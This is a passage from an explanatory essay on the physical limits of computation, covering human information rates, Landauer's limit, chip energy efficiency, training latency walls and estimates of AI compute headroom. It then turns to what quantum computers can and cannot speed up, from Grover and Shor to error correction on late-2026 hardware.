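People also act on very little information per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements from typing, games, memory contests and laboratory tests. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, where competitors memorize a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking, one record holder took 5.5 seconds to memorize an arrangement that takes 65 bits to specify, or about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards reached 18 bits per second, and estimates for reading are 28 to 45.

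The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than 100 million times the typist's output. Zheng and Meister regard this gap as one of the largest unexplained numbers in brain science.

The rate includes only choices that change the outcome of a task, so pressing the same key harder adds nothing (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). A brain can therefore compute quickly and still have a low rate. A chess player who spends three minutes choosing among 32 moves produces five bits, or less than 0.03 bits per second, however much thought goes into the choice.

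One objection is that people may absorb much more information without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Their visual systems adapted to line orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, but learning this takes only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. The reply is weak because it covers only one simple statistic. People know about 5,000 faces on average, and telling them apart must take far more than a few bits.

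The clearest opportunity for machines is in communication. People share what they know mainly through speech and writing, at tens of bits per second, while ordinary links between computers carry billions.

### The brain beside Landauer's limit

At body temperature, about 310 K, Landauer's limit is 3.0 × 10^−21 joules per erased bit. Carlsmith calculates that a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits. If we allow ten bits per operation, to cover some intermediate steps, the maximum is 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This is 700,000 times the central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s.

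Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient of several standard circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers erased 512 bits. The headroom depends heavily on both this number and the brain estimate:

| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Headroom at 10 erasures per FLOP | Headroom at 512 erasures per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 70 million times | 1.3 million times |
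| 10^15 | 700,000 times | 13,000 times |
| 10^17 | 7,000 times | 130 times |
| 10^21 | none | none |

If matching a brain took 10^21 FLOP/s, no conventional computer could do it on 20 watts. Carlsmith considers so high a requirement unlikely, partly because brain tissue seems to use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, which is at least a million times kT for each of the thousands of synapses it reaches. Some biological processes are much more efficient, such as protein synthesis, which comes within about a factor of ten of the limit.

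Landauer's limit would not restrict the brain in the same way if neurons computed reversibly. Michael Frank, an expert on reversible computing whom Carlsmith consulted, thought some processes in the brain might be close to reversible but saw no general sign that biology works the way reversible computers would.

### How efficient chips are

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when it came out in 2022, performs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. At its full power of 700 watts it reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches the central estimate for the brain but uses 35 times as much power. The H100 is almost three times as efficient as the brain if the brain performs the equivalent of only 10^13 FLOP/s, but the brain is about 3,600 times as efficient if the figure is 10^17. This difference has a limited effect on cost, because an H100 running at full power uses only seven cents'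 worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimated how much further the present kind of chip could improve. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for sending signals along wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

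Q is the energy per transistor switch and N the number of switches per FLOP. C is the wire capacitance per metre, L the average wire length, W the number of wires charged per FLOP, and V the voltage. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.1 volts, the range in the model, would cut the wiring energy 36-fold. But a weaker signal is harder to tell from random noise, which also prevents nerve fibres from shrinking.

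None of these quantities has a well-established limit. Ho and colleagues assumed between 30 and 3,000 switches per FLOP, for example, and let the energy per switch go as low as about ten times Landauer's limit. They sampled at random from such ranges and got a central estimate of 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule for 16-bit numbers. That is about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

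Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that efficiency doubles about every two years. Some improvement can come from shorter numbers. In the model by Ho and colleagues, a 4-bit operation uses a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Designers can't repeat this saving indefinitely, because the numbers eventually become too imprecise for the work.

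### Memory, wiring and delay

Clock speeds have hardly changed since 2004, and chips often have to wait for data. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* reports that arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold over 20 years, while the rate at which the main type of memory delivers data rose only 30-fold. Constantin calculated that if memory remained the bottleneck, a model of the scale then expected of GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in 2025. Extending one hardware trend for decades is risky because engineers may find ways around the bottleneck, and Constantin had described some, including memory stacked in layers and algorithms that fetch data less often.

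Large training runs also depend on traffic between chips. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of the bottlenecks in AI computing, puts the flow of training text at less than one megabyte per second, because text is compact. The chips exchange far more data as they combine their results, and the layout of the network limits the speed of this exchange.

Delay limits how fast a model can be trained, even with extra chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and adjust the model's parameters, and the next step has to start from the adjusted parameters. More chips can process a larger batch in the same time, but beyond a certain batch size, extra text barely improves the adjustment.

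*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that, with H100-era technology, moving data starts to leave chips idle more often in training runs above 10^28 FLOP. It concludes that delays make runs above 10^31 FLOP infeasible. For comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

A rough calculation shows how such a "latency wall" arises. Suppose each step takes at least a hundredth of a second because signals must pass through every layer of the network and back. A 90-day run then has time for at most about 780 million steps. If a batch can usefully contain ten million tokens, the run can process 7.8 × 10^15 tokens. By common rules of thumb, the best model for that much text has one parameter for every 20 tokens, and training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. This puts the limit for the run at about 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP.

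Engineers could move the wall if they found ways to use larger batches, or if they cut latency tenfold and greatly increased the network's capacity. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* estimates that such changes could allow runs at least a few orders of magnitude larger. The wall applies only to training a single model. A developer can run millions of copies of the finished model, because the copies hardly need to communicate with each other.

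The world's energy supply would allow much larger runs than the latency wall does. Ho and colleagues calculate that one year's supply could power about 10^35 FLOP at their estimated limit of efficiency. Even at the H100's efficiency, it could power 7 × 10^32 FLOP, 70 times the latency limit.

### Adding up the headroom

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines software, chip design and chip production in one estimate. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it describes the estimate as a rough research note. It measures headroom in effective compute:

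| Source of growth | Headroom in orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | AI can learn far more efficiently than a brain |
| Better chips | 6 | Chips can approach Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | Solar power can raise the world's total energy supply about 3,000-fold |
| More chips, with all the Sun's output | 14 | Solar collectors can surround the Sun |

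Forethought adds the orders of magnitude from each source of gains because the gains multiply one another. The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 with all the Sun's output. This assumes that the gains are independent, which may not hold, since past software gains often depended on the amount of hardware.

**Software.** At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Forethought guessed that training it would take 10^29 FLOP. If a FLOP in GPT-6 were as useful as one in a brain, people would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6, so software could improve by that factor just by catching up with them.

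Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders for learning better than a brain. These come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which gives a range for each possible improvement:

- 10 to 100,000 times from more training data for each connection
- 3 to 10 times from spending more of the time on relevant material
- 3 to 300 times from better teaching material
- 3 to 100 times from escaping the brain's physical constraints
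- 3 to 10 times from combining the traits of the ablest people
- 3 to 30 times from a better learning algorithm
- 3 to 10 times from better communication between copies

Multiplying the low figures gives about 7,000, and the high ones 9 × 10^13. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10^10 because some of the improvements may overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude for catching up with people gives a total of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

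The five orders of magnitude for catching up are the weakest part of the estimate because they depend on how much computation a developer uses. *How quick and big* assumes a training run of 10^28 FLOP instead of 10^29, which removes one order of magnitude without changing what software could achieve. Uncertainty about the brain adds or removes another two.

The largest improvement on the list, more training data, is also doubtful. It relies on a rule of thumb that language models use training compute most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and Forethought counts one piece of data per second, or only about 10^9 in 30 years. But that rate is arbitrary, since each eye can send the brain tens of millions of bits a second. Even if the count is right, the improvement requires training a smaller network on far more data, and for many subjects that data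 may not exist.

There are good reasons to expect some improvement over the brain. A synapse can adjust only to signals near it, while training a neural network adjusts every parameter according to the final error. An artificial network can also reuse the same parameters in many places. Nobody has measured how large these advantages are. The largest historical gain that Forethought cites is a hundredfold increase in training efficiency over three years. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one author called the paper's allowance for further fundamental improvements "especially ungrounded". That allowance was based on guesses from various people, and others reviewed the results.

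**Chip technology.** The estimate of six orders of magnitude has a firmer basis in physics. Forethought starts from Landauer's limit at room temperature, about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, and assumes that each FLOP requires ten erasures. The limit is then 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude above the roughly 10^13 that current chips achieve with low-precision numbers. If each FLOP requires 512 erasures, the gap falls to 4.8 orders of magnitude.

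The need for reliability narrows the gap further. If only kT ln 2 of energy held a switch in place, thermal noise could flip it about half the time. Keeping the chance of an accidental flip below one in 10^15 takes about 35 kT, or 50 times Landauer's limit, and a conventional circuit loses that energy whenever it switches. Together with the 512 erasures, this leaves about three orders of magnitude of possible improvement, not much more than Ho and colleagues expect from present technology. Going much further would probably require reversible computing or a very different way of doing arithmetic.

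Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together, these increases imply that chip production could grow 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to five.

The solar figure of 3,000 times the world's present electricity use is about 10,500 terawatts, since average use is about 3.5 terawatts. Panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight they receive would need about 42,000 terawatts of sunlight to produce that much. Only about 28,000 terawatts reach all the land on Earth, so the panels would have to cover every continent and a large area of ocean. Covering 1% of the land would provide about 70 terawatts, or 20 times present electricity use. If AI's share of electricity also grew 100-fold, chip production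 could grow about 2,000-fold, or slightly more than three orders of magnitude.

More cautious figures reduce the total from 23 orders of magnitude to 12. *How quick and big* gives six orders as its low estimate for software, and the calculations above give about three each for chip technology and production on Earth. Twelve orders is still a trillion-fold increase in effective compute, though nobody knows how much ability it would bring.

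The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, which accounts for Forethought's further nine orders of magnitude. Capturing most of it would take an enormous number of collectors in space. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so computers spread around it could share results but not work closely together on one fast calculation.

### Present growth

Chip production is growing quickly from a small base. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year.

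The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had a power capacity of about 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*. That much power would run 47 million human brains at 20 watts each. Chips as efficient as the H100 would deliver 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the same power, equal to 1.3 million brains at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

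Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). This is less than 2% of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency expects the total to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), which also reports that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment are holding back growth. Developers face these obstacles long before the supply of sunlight limits them.

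### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that this heat will become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computation keeps growing exponentially. They point out that solar and wind power redirect energy that already reaches the Earth, while fossil fuels and nuclear power release additional heat. They do not calculate how much heat the planet can tolerate, but suggest that the climate could change abruptly once the heat passes some threshold.

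By a rough calculation, human energy use is far below the level at which its waste heat would warm the planet dangerously. The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre into space, and this rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Adding 1% to this flow would take about 1,200 terawatts and warm the planet by about 0.6 °C, though feedbacks such as extra water vapour could double or triple the warming. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Data centres account for less than 0.06 terawatts of that, so data centres' heat has almost no direct effect on global temperature.

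Waste heat would matter at the scale of Forethought's Earth-based estimate. If nuclear plants supplied 10,000 terawatts of electricity, the heat released by using that electricity would alone warm the planet by more than 5 °C, before any climate feedbacks. Solar power would add much less heat, though still some, because dark panels absorb sunlight that pale desert sand would have reflected.

Computers in space would keep their heat away from the Earth, but Zhu and Zhu note that without air or water around them, they could lose heat only by radiation. A flat panel at 300 K that radiates from both sides sheds about 920 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of panels. At 350 K the panels could be about half that size, but the chips would also have to run hotter, which makes them leak more current.

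## What quantum computers can and cannot speed up

Better chips carry out more steps per second or per joule, while quantum computers can solve some problems in far fewer steps. They store information in qubits, which can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. Each value has an amplitude, a number that can be positive, negative or complex. The square of the amplitude's size is the probability of measuring that value. For example, a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. Measurement ends the superposition, so measuring the qubit again gives the same result.

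Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can cancel each other, an effect called interference. One common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns 0 into a superposition with amplitudes of 0.71 for both 0 and 1. It turns 1 into the same superposition, except that the amplitude for 1 is −0.71. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through the gate twice. The route to 1 that passes through 0 contributes 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, and the route that passes through 1 contributes 0.71 × (−0.71) ≈ −0.5. These cancel, so the qubit always ends at 0. If someone measures it between the two gates, the final result is random.

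### Why a quantum computer cannot read off the best answer

Three hundred qubits have 2^300 amplitudes, one for each string of 300 zeros and ones. That is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Suppose the wedding organizer from the 3-SAT example uses a quantum computer to place 100 guests. It can put all 2^100 arrangements into superposition and check them against the rules in a single run, but a measurement then gives only one arrangement at random, which the organizer could have got by tossing 100 coins. So a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and pick the best, as popular accounts sometimes suggest. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before anyone measures, and researchers know how to do this quickly only for certain problems.

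Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that n qubits on their own can deliver at most n bits to whoever measures them. Therefore, no one can store data in all 2^n amplitudes and read it all back.

An ordinary, or classical, computer can do everything a quantum computer does, given enough time and memory. It keeps a list of the amplitudes and updates them after each operation. For 50 qubits, the list has about 10^15 numbers and takes up 18 petabytes, and each extra qubit doubles it. Quantum computers can therefore save time or memory, but they cannot solve the halting problem, and Gödel's theorems still apply to them.

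### Searching in the square root of the steps

In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching an unsorted list. Suppose one of four boxes contains a prize. Each box starts with an amplitude of 0.5. Checking all four in superposition flips the sign of the prize box's amplitude to −0.5, which makes the average of the four 0.25. The next operation reflects every amplitude about this average, so 0.5 becomes 0 and −0.5 becomes 1. A measurement then finds the prize with certainty after a single check. Someone opening the boxes one by one needs 2.25 checks on average to locate it.

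With a million boxes, the prize starts with an amplitude of 0.001, and each round at first adds about 0.002. After about 785 rounds the amplitude is close to 1, whereas an ordinary search takes about 500,000 checks on average. Grover's method needs about 0.785 × √N rounds for N boxes. Cutting the number of steps from N to about the square root of N is called a quadratic speed-up.

No quantum method can do fundamentally better. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) credits the proof to Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani in 1997. The proof can be explained by comparing two runs of the same algorithm, one with no prize and one with a prize in one of N boxes. In the run without a prize, the squared amplitudes of the boxes add up to at most one at each check. Over T checks they add up to at most T, so at least one box has a total of no more than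 T/N. Putting the prize in that box changes the computer's state at each check by at most twice the box's amplitude, and over all T checks the changes total no more than 2T/√N. If T is much smaller than √N, the two runs end in almost identical states, and no measurement can reliably reveal whether there is a prize.

The proof covers only searches where checking an item reveals nothing about the others. Many real problems have structure that classical methods can exploit. For the 100 wedding guests, Grover's method takes about 2^50, or 10^15, rounds, while the best classical methods known before 2026 need only about 400 billion steps on ordinary computers. Using Grover's method to speed up a good classical algorithm cuts the number of rounds to about 1.155^100, or two million, but this still grows exponentially with the number of guests. Blanc and colleagues note that decades of effort have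 produced no efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest problems in NP.

### Factoring and simulating matter

Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring whole numbers gives a far larger speed-up. Its method can factor 15 using the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, repeating in that order. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and subtracting 1 and adding 1 gives 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

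For the 617-digit numbers in common encryption keys, the cycle is far too long to write down. Shor's algorithm computes the remainders for a superposition of very many powers. It then applies an operation that makes the amplitudes cancel at almost all values, leaving those that reveal the length of the cycle. This works because the remainders repeat with perfect regularity. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of digits, while for the best known classical methods it grows almost exponentially. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

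Quantum computers can also simulate other quantum systems. A classical computer may need 2^n amplitudes to describe n interacting particles with two states each, while a quantum computer needs only about n qubits. One target is FeMoco, the cluster of metal atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that calculating one of FeMoco's energy levels would take 1,459 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum information, each built from many physical qubits) and a billion Toffoli gates. Breaking a 2,048-bit encryption key would take 1,399 logical qubits and 700 million gates. Chemists already have good classical approximations for many other molecules, so the quantum advantage is greatest where electrons interact too strongly for those approximations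 to work.

### Why huge speed-ups need structure

Shor's algorithm works only on inputs with a repeating pattern, and hardly any inputs have one. Researchers had long suspected that every exponential speed-up needs some structure like this. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was the missing step in proving a version of this idea.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents a proof found by instances of a non-public Anthropic model and checked by the Lean proof assistant. The theorem concerns a quantum algorithm that looks up bits of its input T times, possibly in superposition, and then answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree d at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability when that bit is flipped. The theorem states that if the probability has variance v across all inputs,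 at least one bit has influence at least (v/d)^7.

This gives a classical computer a way to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, works out how the probability depends on the remaining bits, and repeats. Once no bit has much influence, the theorem implies that the probability is nearly constant, so the computer can stop and report its average. To come within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of inputs, it has to read at most:

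(4T)^8 × ε^−14 × δ^−8 bits

For an algorithm with ten look-ups, and with ε and δ both set to 0.1, this is about 7 × 10^34 bits. The formula therefore rules out an exponential saving on most inputs but is no use for simulating a real quantum computer. It also counts only how often the algorithm reads its input, not the other work it does. *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (Aaronson, 2022) describes our knowledge of full quantum computations as "radically incomplete" compared with our knowledge of look-ups.

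The result applies only to yes-or-no questions. Blanc and colleagues point out that the equivalent claim for search problems is false. Yamakawa and Zhandry constructed a search problem in which the input is completely random and a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer look-ups than a classical computer.

For AI, the phrase "most inputs" matters more. Nearly all strings of bits look like static, but photographs and sentences are among the few that do not. The theorem therefore does not rule out that real data have structure that interference can exploit. Someone would still have to find that structure, and the regularities that neural networks learn from text do not look much like the strict repetition that Shor's algorithm exploits.

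### Fast linear algebra and its bottlenecks

Much of the hope for quantum AI goes back to 2009, when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published the HHL algorithm for solving systems of linear equations. A classical computer needs at least a billion steps just to write down the solution to a system with a billion unknowns. HHL represents that solution in the amplitudes of 30 qubits, which have 2^30, or about a billion, amplitudes, and its number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the system's size. The equations have to be sparse, meaning that each involves only a few of the unknowns, and well-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

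Moving data in and out of a quantum computer can cancel its speed advantage. Reading in a billion numbers takes about a billion steps. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) explains that many algorithms therefore assume a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which can look up many stored items in superposition. The leading design finds an item quickly but needs a number of components proportional to the size of the memory. Correcting errors in all of them would remove the speed advantage. Gundlach's group thinks a reliable QRAM may be as hard to build as the quantum computer itself, or may not be feasible.

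Reading the answer is no easier. By Holevo's theorem, measuring 30 qubits gives at most 30 bits, so recovering all billion values takes on the order of a billion runs. HHL is useful only for computing a summary of the solution, such as the total heat from a power grid rather than the current in every wire.

Several claimed speed-ups have also disappeared because somebody found a better classical algorithm. The best-known case is a 2016 quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any classical method. In 2018 Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that was nearly as good (Aaronson, *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*).

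Tang explains that this was possible because quantum algorithms of this kind usually assume that a few patterns explain most of the data. A table of film ratings, for example, may mostly reflect a handful of tastes. Without such strong patterns, a measurement could not extract a useful signal. But patterns that strong also show up in a very small sample of the table, if the sample favours the largest entries. A classical computer can therefore use the sample and skip most of the data.

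Researchers have also tried replacing neural networks with quantum circuits that have adjustable settings. Training adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces the error, but in many of these circuits changing a setting barely changes the error, so that direction is hard to find. Gundlach and colleagues cite careful comparisons in which such circuits showed little or no advantage over ordinary methods. They add that nobody can test large circuits until the hardware exists, and that deep learning developed mostly through experiment.

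### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Fewer steps do not help if each step costs much more. Gundlach and colleagues compared how much work a dollar buys on a superconducting quantum computer and on Nvidia's H100 chips, using 2025 rental prices. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit processor, while an H100 cost $2 to $4 per hour. The quantum computer's disadvantage has three parts:

- Its operations are about 10^3 times slower than an H100's.
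- Error correction slows it by another factor of about 10^2.
- A dollar buys about 10^8 times as much parallel processing on H100s.

Multiplying these gives a disadvantage of 10^13. If a classical search takes N steps, a quantum search takes √N steps that each cost 10^13 times as much. The two methods cost the same when:

10^13 × √N = N, so N = 10^26

At that size, either search would cost about $100 million at these prices. The quantum search would take about 16 years, because it needs 10^13 steps one after another and runs 20,000 error-corrected steps per second. Adding machines helps less than it does for a classical search, because 100 quantum computers that each search a hundredth of the list finish only ten times sooner. Finishing in a month would take about 36,000 machines and raise the total cost about 190-fold, so the quantum search would no longer break even with the classical one.

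The figure of 10^13 is very rough. IBM's 27-qubit processor is too small to run any of these algorithms with error correction, so its price is a poor guide to the price of a machine that could. The comparison also favors quantum computers by treating a single quantum gate as equal to a whole FLOP, which consists of many elementary operations. The break-even size depends on the square of the disadvantage, so hardware progress that made quantum computing a million times cheaper relative to classical computing would lower it from 10^26 to 10^14.

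One possible use in AI is hyperparameter search, which means trying out settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how much each example changes the network. The largest such search Gundlach's group found in deep learning used several hundred experiments, but the group forecasts that quantum search would break even only at a size of about 10^24. Each experiment would also have to run inside the quantum computer and give the same result every time, since Grover's method fails when the results are noisy.

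Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, is another candidate for a quantum speedup. For matrices with N rows, a quantum method takes about N² steps, or more if the answer has to be precise, compared with N³ for the method taught in school. With the same disadvantage of 10^13, the quantum method breaks even at N = 10^13. The matrices in Meta's largest Llama 3 model have about 16,000 rows. Gundlach and colleagues wrote that most researchers expected classical methods to approach N² eventually. The 2026 proof that no classical method can do fundamentally better than N^2.25 means that the quantum method would keep a small advantage in theory. But if a practical classical method reached N^2.25, the quantum method would break even only at N = 10^52.

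An exponential speed-up would break even at a much smaller problem size. If a task takes N classical steps but only log₂ N quantum ones, the break-even size is about 5 × 10^14, roughly 14 times the number of tokens in Qwen3's training text. Gundlach and colleagues mention that a quantum method for grouping similar items might achieve such a speed-up. Developers already group similar items to remove duplicates from training data. The quantum version needs QRAM and data that fall into clearly separate groups.

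### A saving in memory instead of time

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to load data without QRAM. The quantum computer receives randomly chosen examples one at a time, uses each to adjust its qubits slightly, and discards it.

In the simplest case, the data are a table with a "yes" or "no" at each of 1,000 addresses, and the computer has to flip the sign of the amplitude at every "yes". Amplitudes can be complex numbers, so flipping the sign is the same as turning the amplitude by 180 degrees. Suppose the computer receives 100,000 random samples and, for each "yes", turns the amplitude at that address by 1.8 degrees. Each address comes up about 100 times, so the amplitude at each "yes" address turns by about 180 degrees in total. Some addresses come up slightly more or less often than others, but the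 resulting error shrinks if the computer uses more samples and makes each turn proportionally smaller.

All this completes only one look-up of the table in superposition. An algorithm that makes several look-ups needs fresh samples for each, and each look-up must also be more accurate, so ten look-ups take about 100 times as many samples as one. Zhao's group proved that no method can avoid this quadratic growth in samples. They also developed a way to measure the final state that produces a small classical model, which can classify new examples on an ordinary computer.

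Zhao and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, a classical machine needs exponentially more memory than a quantum computer. One is classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive from the words it contains. With D possible words, the number of qubits grows only as a power of log D, while the classical memory must grow almost in proportion to D. Their proof uses data in which each useful fact is scattered across many noisy samples. A classical machine with S bits of memory can carry at most S bits from one batch of samples to the next, so if S is too small, it loses the pieces before it can combine them, even with extra computing time. Tang's classical algorithm does not undermine this result, because it needs the data to be in memory.

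Holevo's theorem still holds because no one could read the data back from the qubits, which retain only the small amount of information the task requires.

The method does not save time in the same way. Every sample has to enter the quantum computer, so the running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data, as *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (July 2026) points out. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical machine with enough memory has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice. Memory is also cheap. A classifier that stores one number for each of a billion features needs about four gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

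Lack of memory matters more when the data keep changing. Zhao's group studied a version of the classification task in which new examples continually replace old ones while the underlying rule stays roughly the same. In this version, a classical machine without enough memory needs vastly more samples, not just more time.

The theorems also require sparse data, such as film reviews, each of which contains only a few of all possible words. The problem must be well-conditioned, and the examples to classify must not lie too close to the line between the two classes. The proof that classical machines need so much memory relies on specially constructed data, so a classical shortcut might still work on ordinary data.

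To test more realistic cases, the group estimated how much memory various methods would need for film reviews and for measurements of gene activity in single cells. In simulations on classical computers, fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. The group left comparisons with methods tailored to each data set for later work.

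The Quantum Frontiers blog post about the work, *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but adds that this would require a universe-sized data set and a matching amount of time. Even at a billion samples per second, reading 10^80 samples would take 10^71 seconds. A more realistic use is at the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes of data per hour and has to discard almost all of it. But proton bunches cross there about 40 million times per second, too fast for a quantum computer that performs 20,000 logical operations per second. Zhao and colleagues think that much of the processing could run in parallel.

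Markidis (2026) notes in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* that the method needs qubits to keep their state while samples arrive, but today's quantum computers usually receive a complete program in advance. Markidis wrote a version that prepares everything in advance and tested it on matching DNA sequences. It worked with relatively few samples, but it gives up the guaranteed memory saving, and its programs were too long for current hardware. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results also do not yet imply any use for large language models.

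### Quantum hardware in late 2026

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations. Proctor and colleagues measured the largest random test programs that leading machines could run successfully, and compared them with the programs needed for useful work:

| Machine or task | Operations in one program | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | 204 | 310,000 |
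| Quantinuum H2-1 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios-1 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios-1 with logical qubits | 40 | 4.9 |
| Needed to break a 2,048-bit key in five days | 250 million | 5,700 |
| Needed for FeMoco in five days | 340 million | 800 |

Quantum computers are already fast enough, or nearly so, but they would have to run programs about 100,000 times longer than they do now. If physical qubits kept improving at the rate of recent years, they would be good enough for this between 2050 and 2070. Error correction could make such programs possible much sooner, because each increase in the number of physical qubits per logical qubit can divide the error rate by a constant factor.

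Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, demonstrated this on Helios, which uses charged atoms as qubits. A logical qubit made from 13 physical qubits had about 550 errors per million correction cycles. The rate fell to 38 per million with 37 physical qubits and to five per million with 73. Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, called the last figure a record low, but it is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. A logical qubit made from 101 superconducting qubits had about 1,430 errors per million cycles, according to *Quantum Technologies* (2026), although superconducting machines complete each cycle much faster.

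By a rough calculation, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 900,000 physical qubits, while Helios has 98. The computation needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million gates, which gives about 10^12 chances for an error if each gate takes one correction cycle. If the twelvefold improvement per step continues, seven more steps would reduce errors enough, and each logical qubit would then need 661 physical ones. Codes that protect many logical qubits together could greatly reduce the total.

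The record also comes from a memory test, in which the logical qubit only had to keep its state. Lavasani's group also tested some logical gates, with about 70 errors per million operations on 37-qubit logical qubits, but a classical computer can easily simulate programs that use only those gates. The gates that make quantum computers powerful are harder to protect from errors. In Proctor and colleagues' experiment with these gates, error correction reduced the longest successful program from 1,504 operations to 40.

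Counting logical qubits can be misleading. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine that made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms, using a code that can detect an error but not correct it. *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows which hardware technology will prove most successful.

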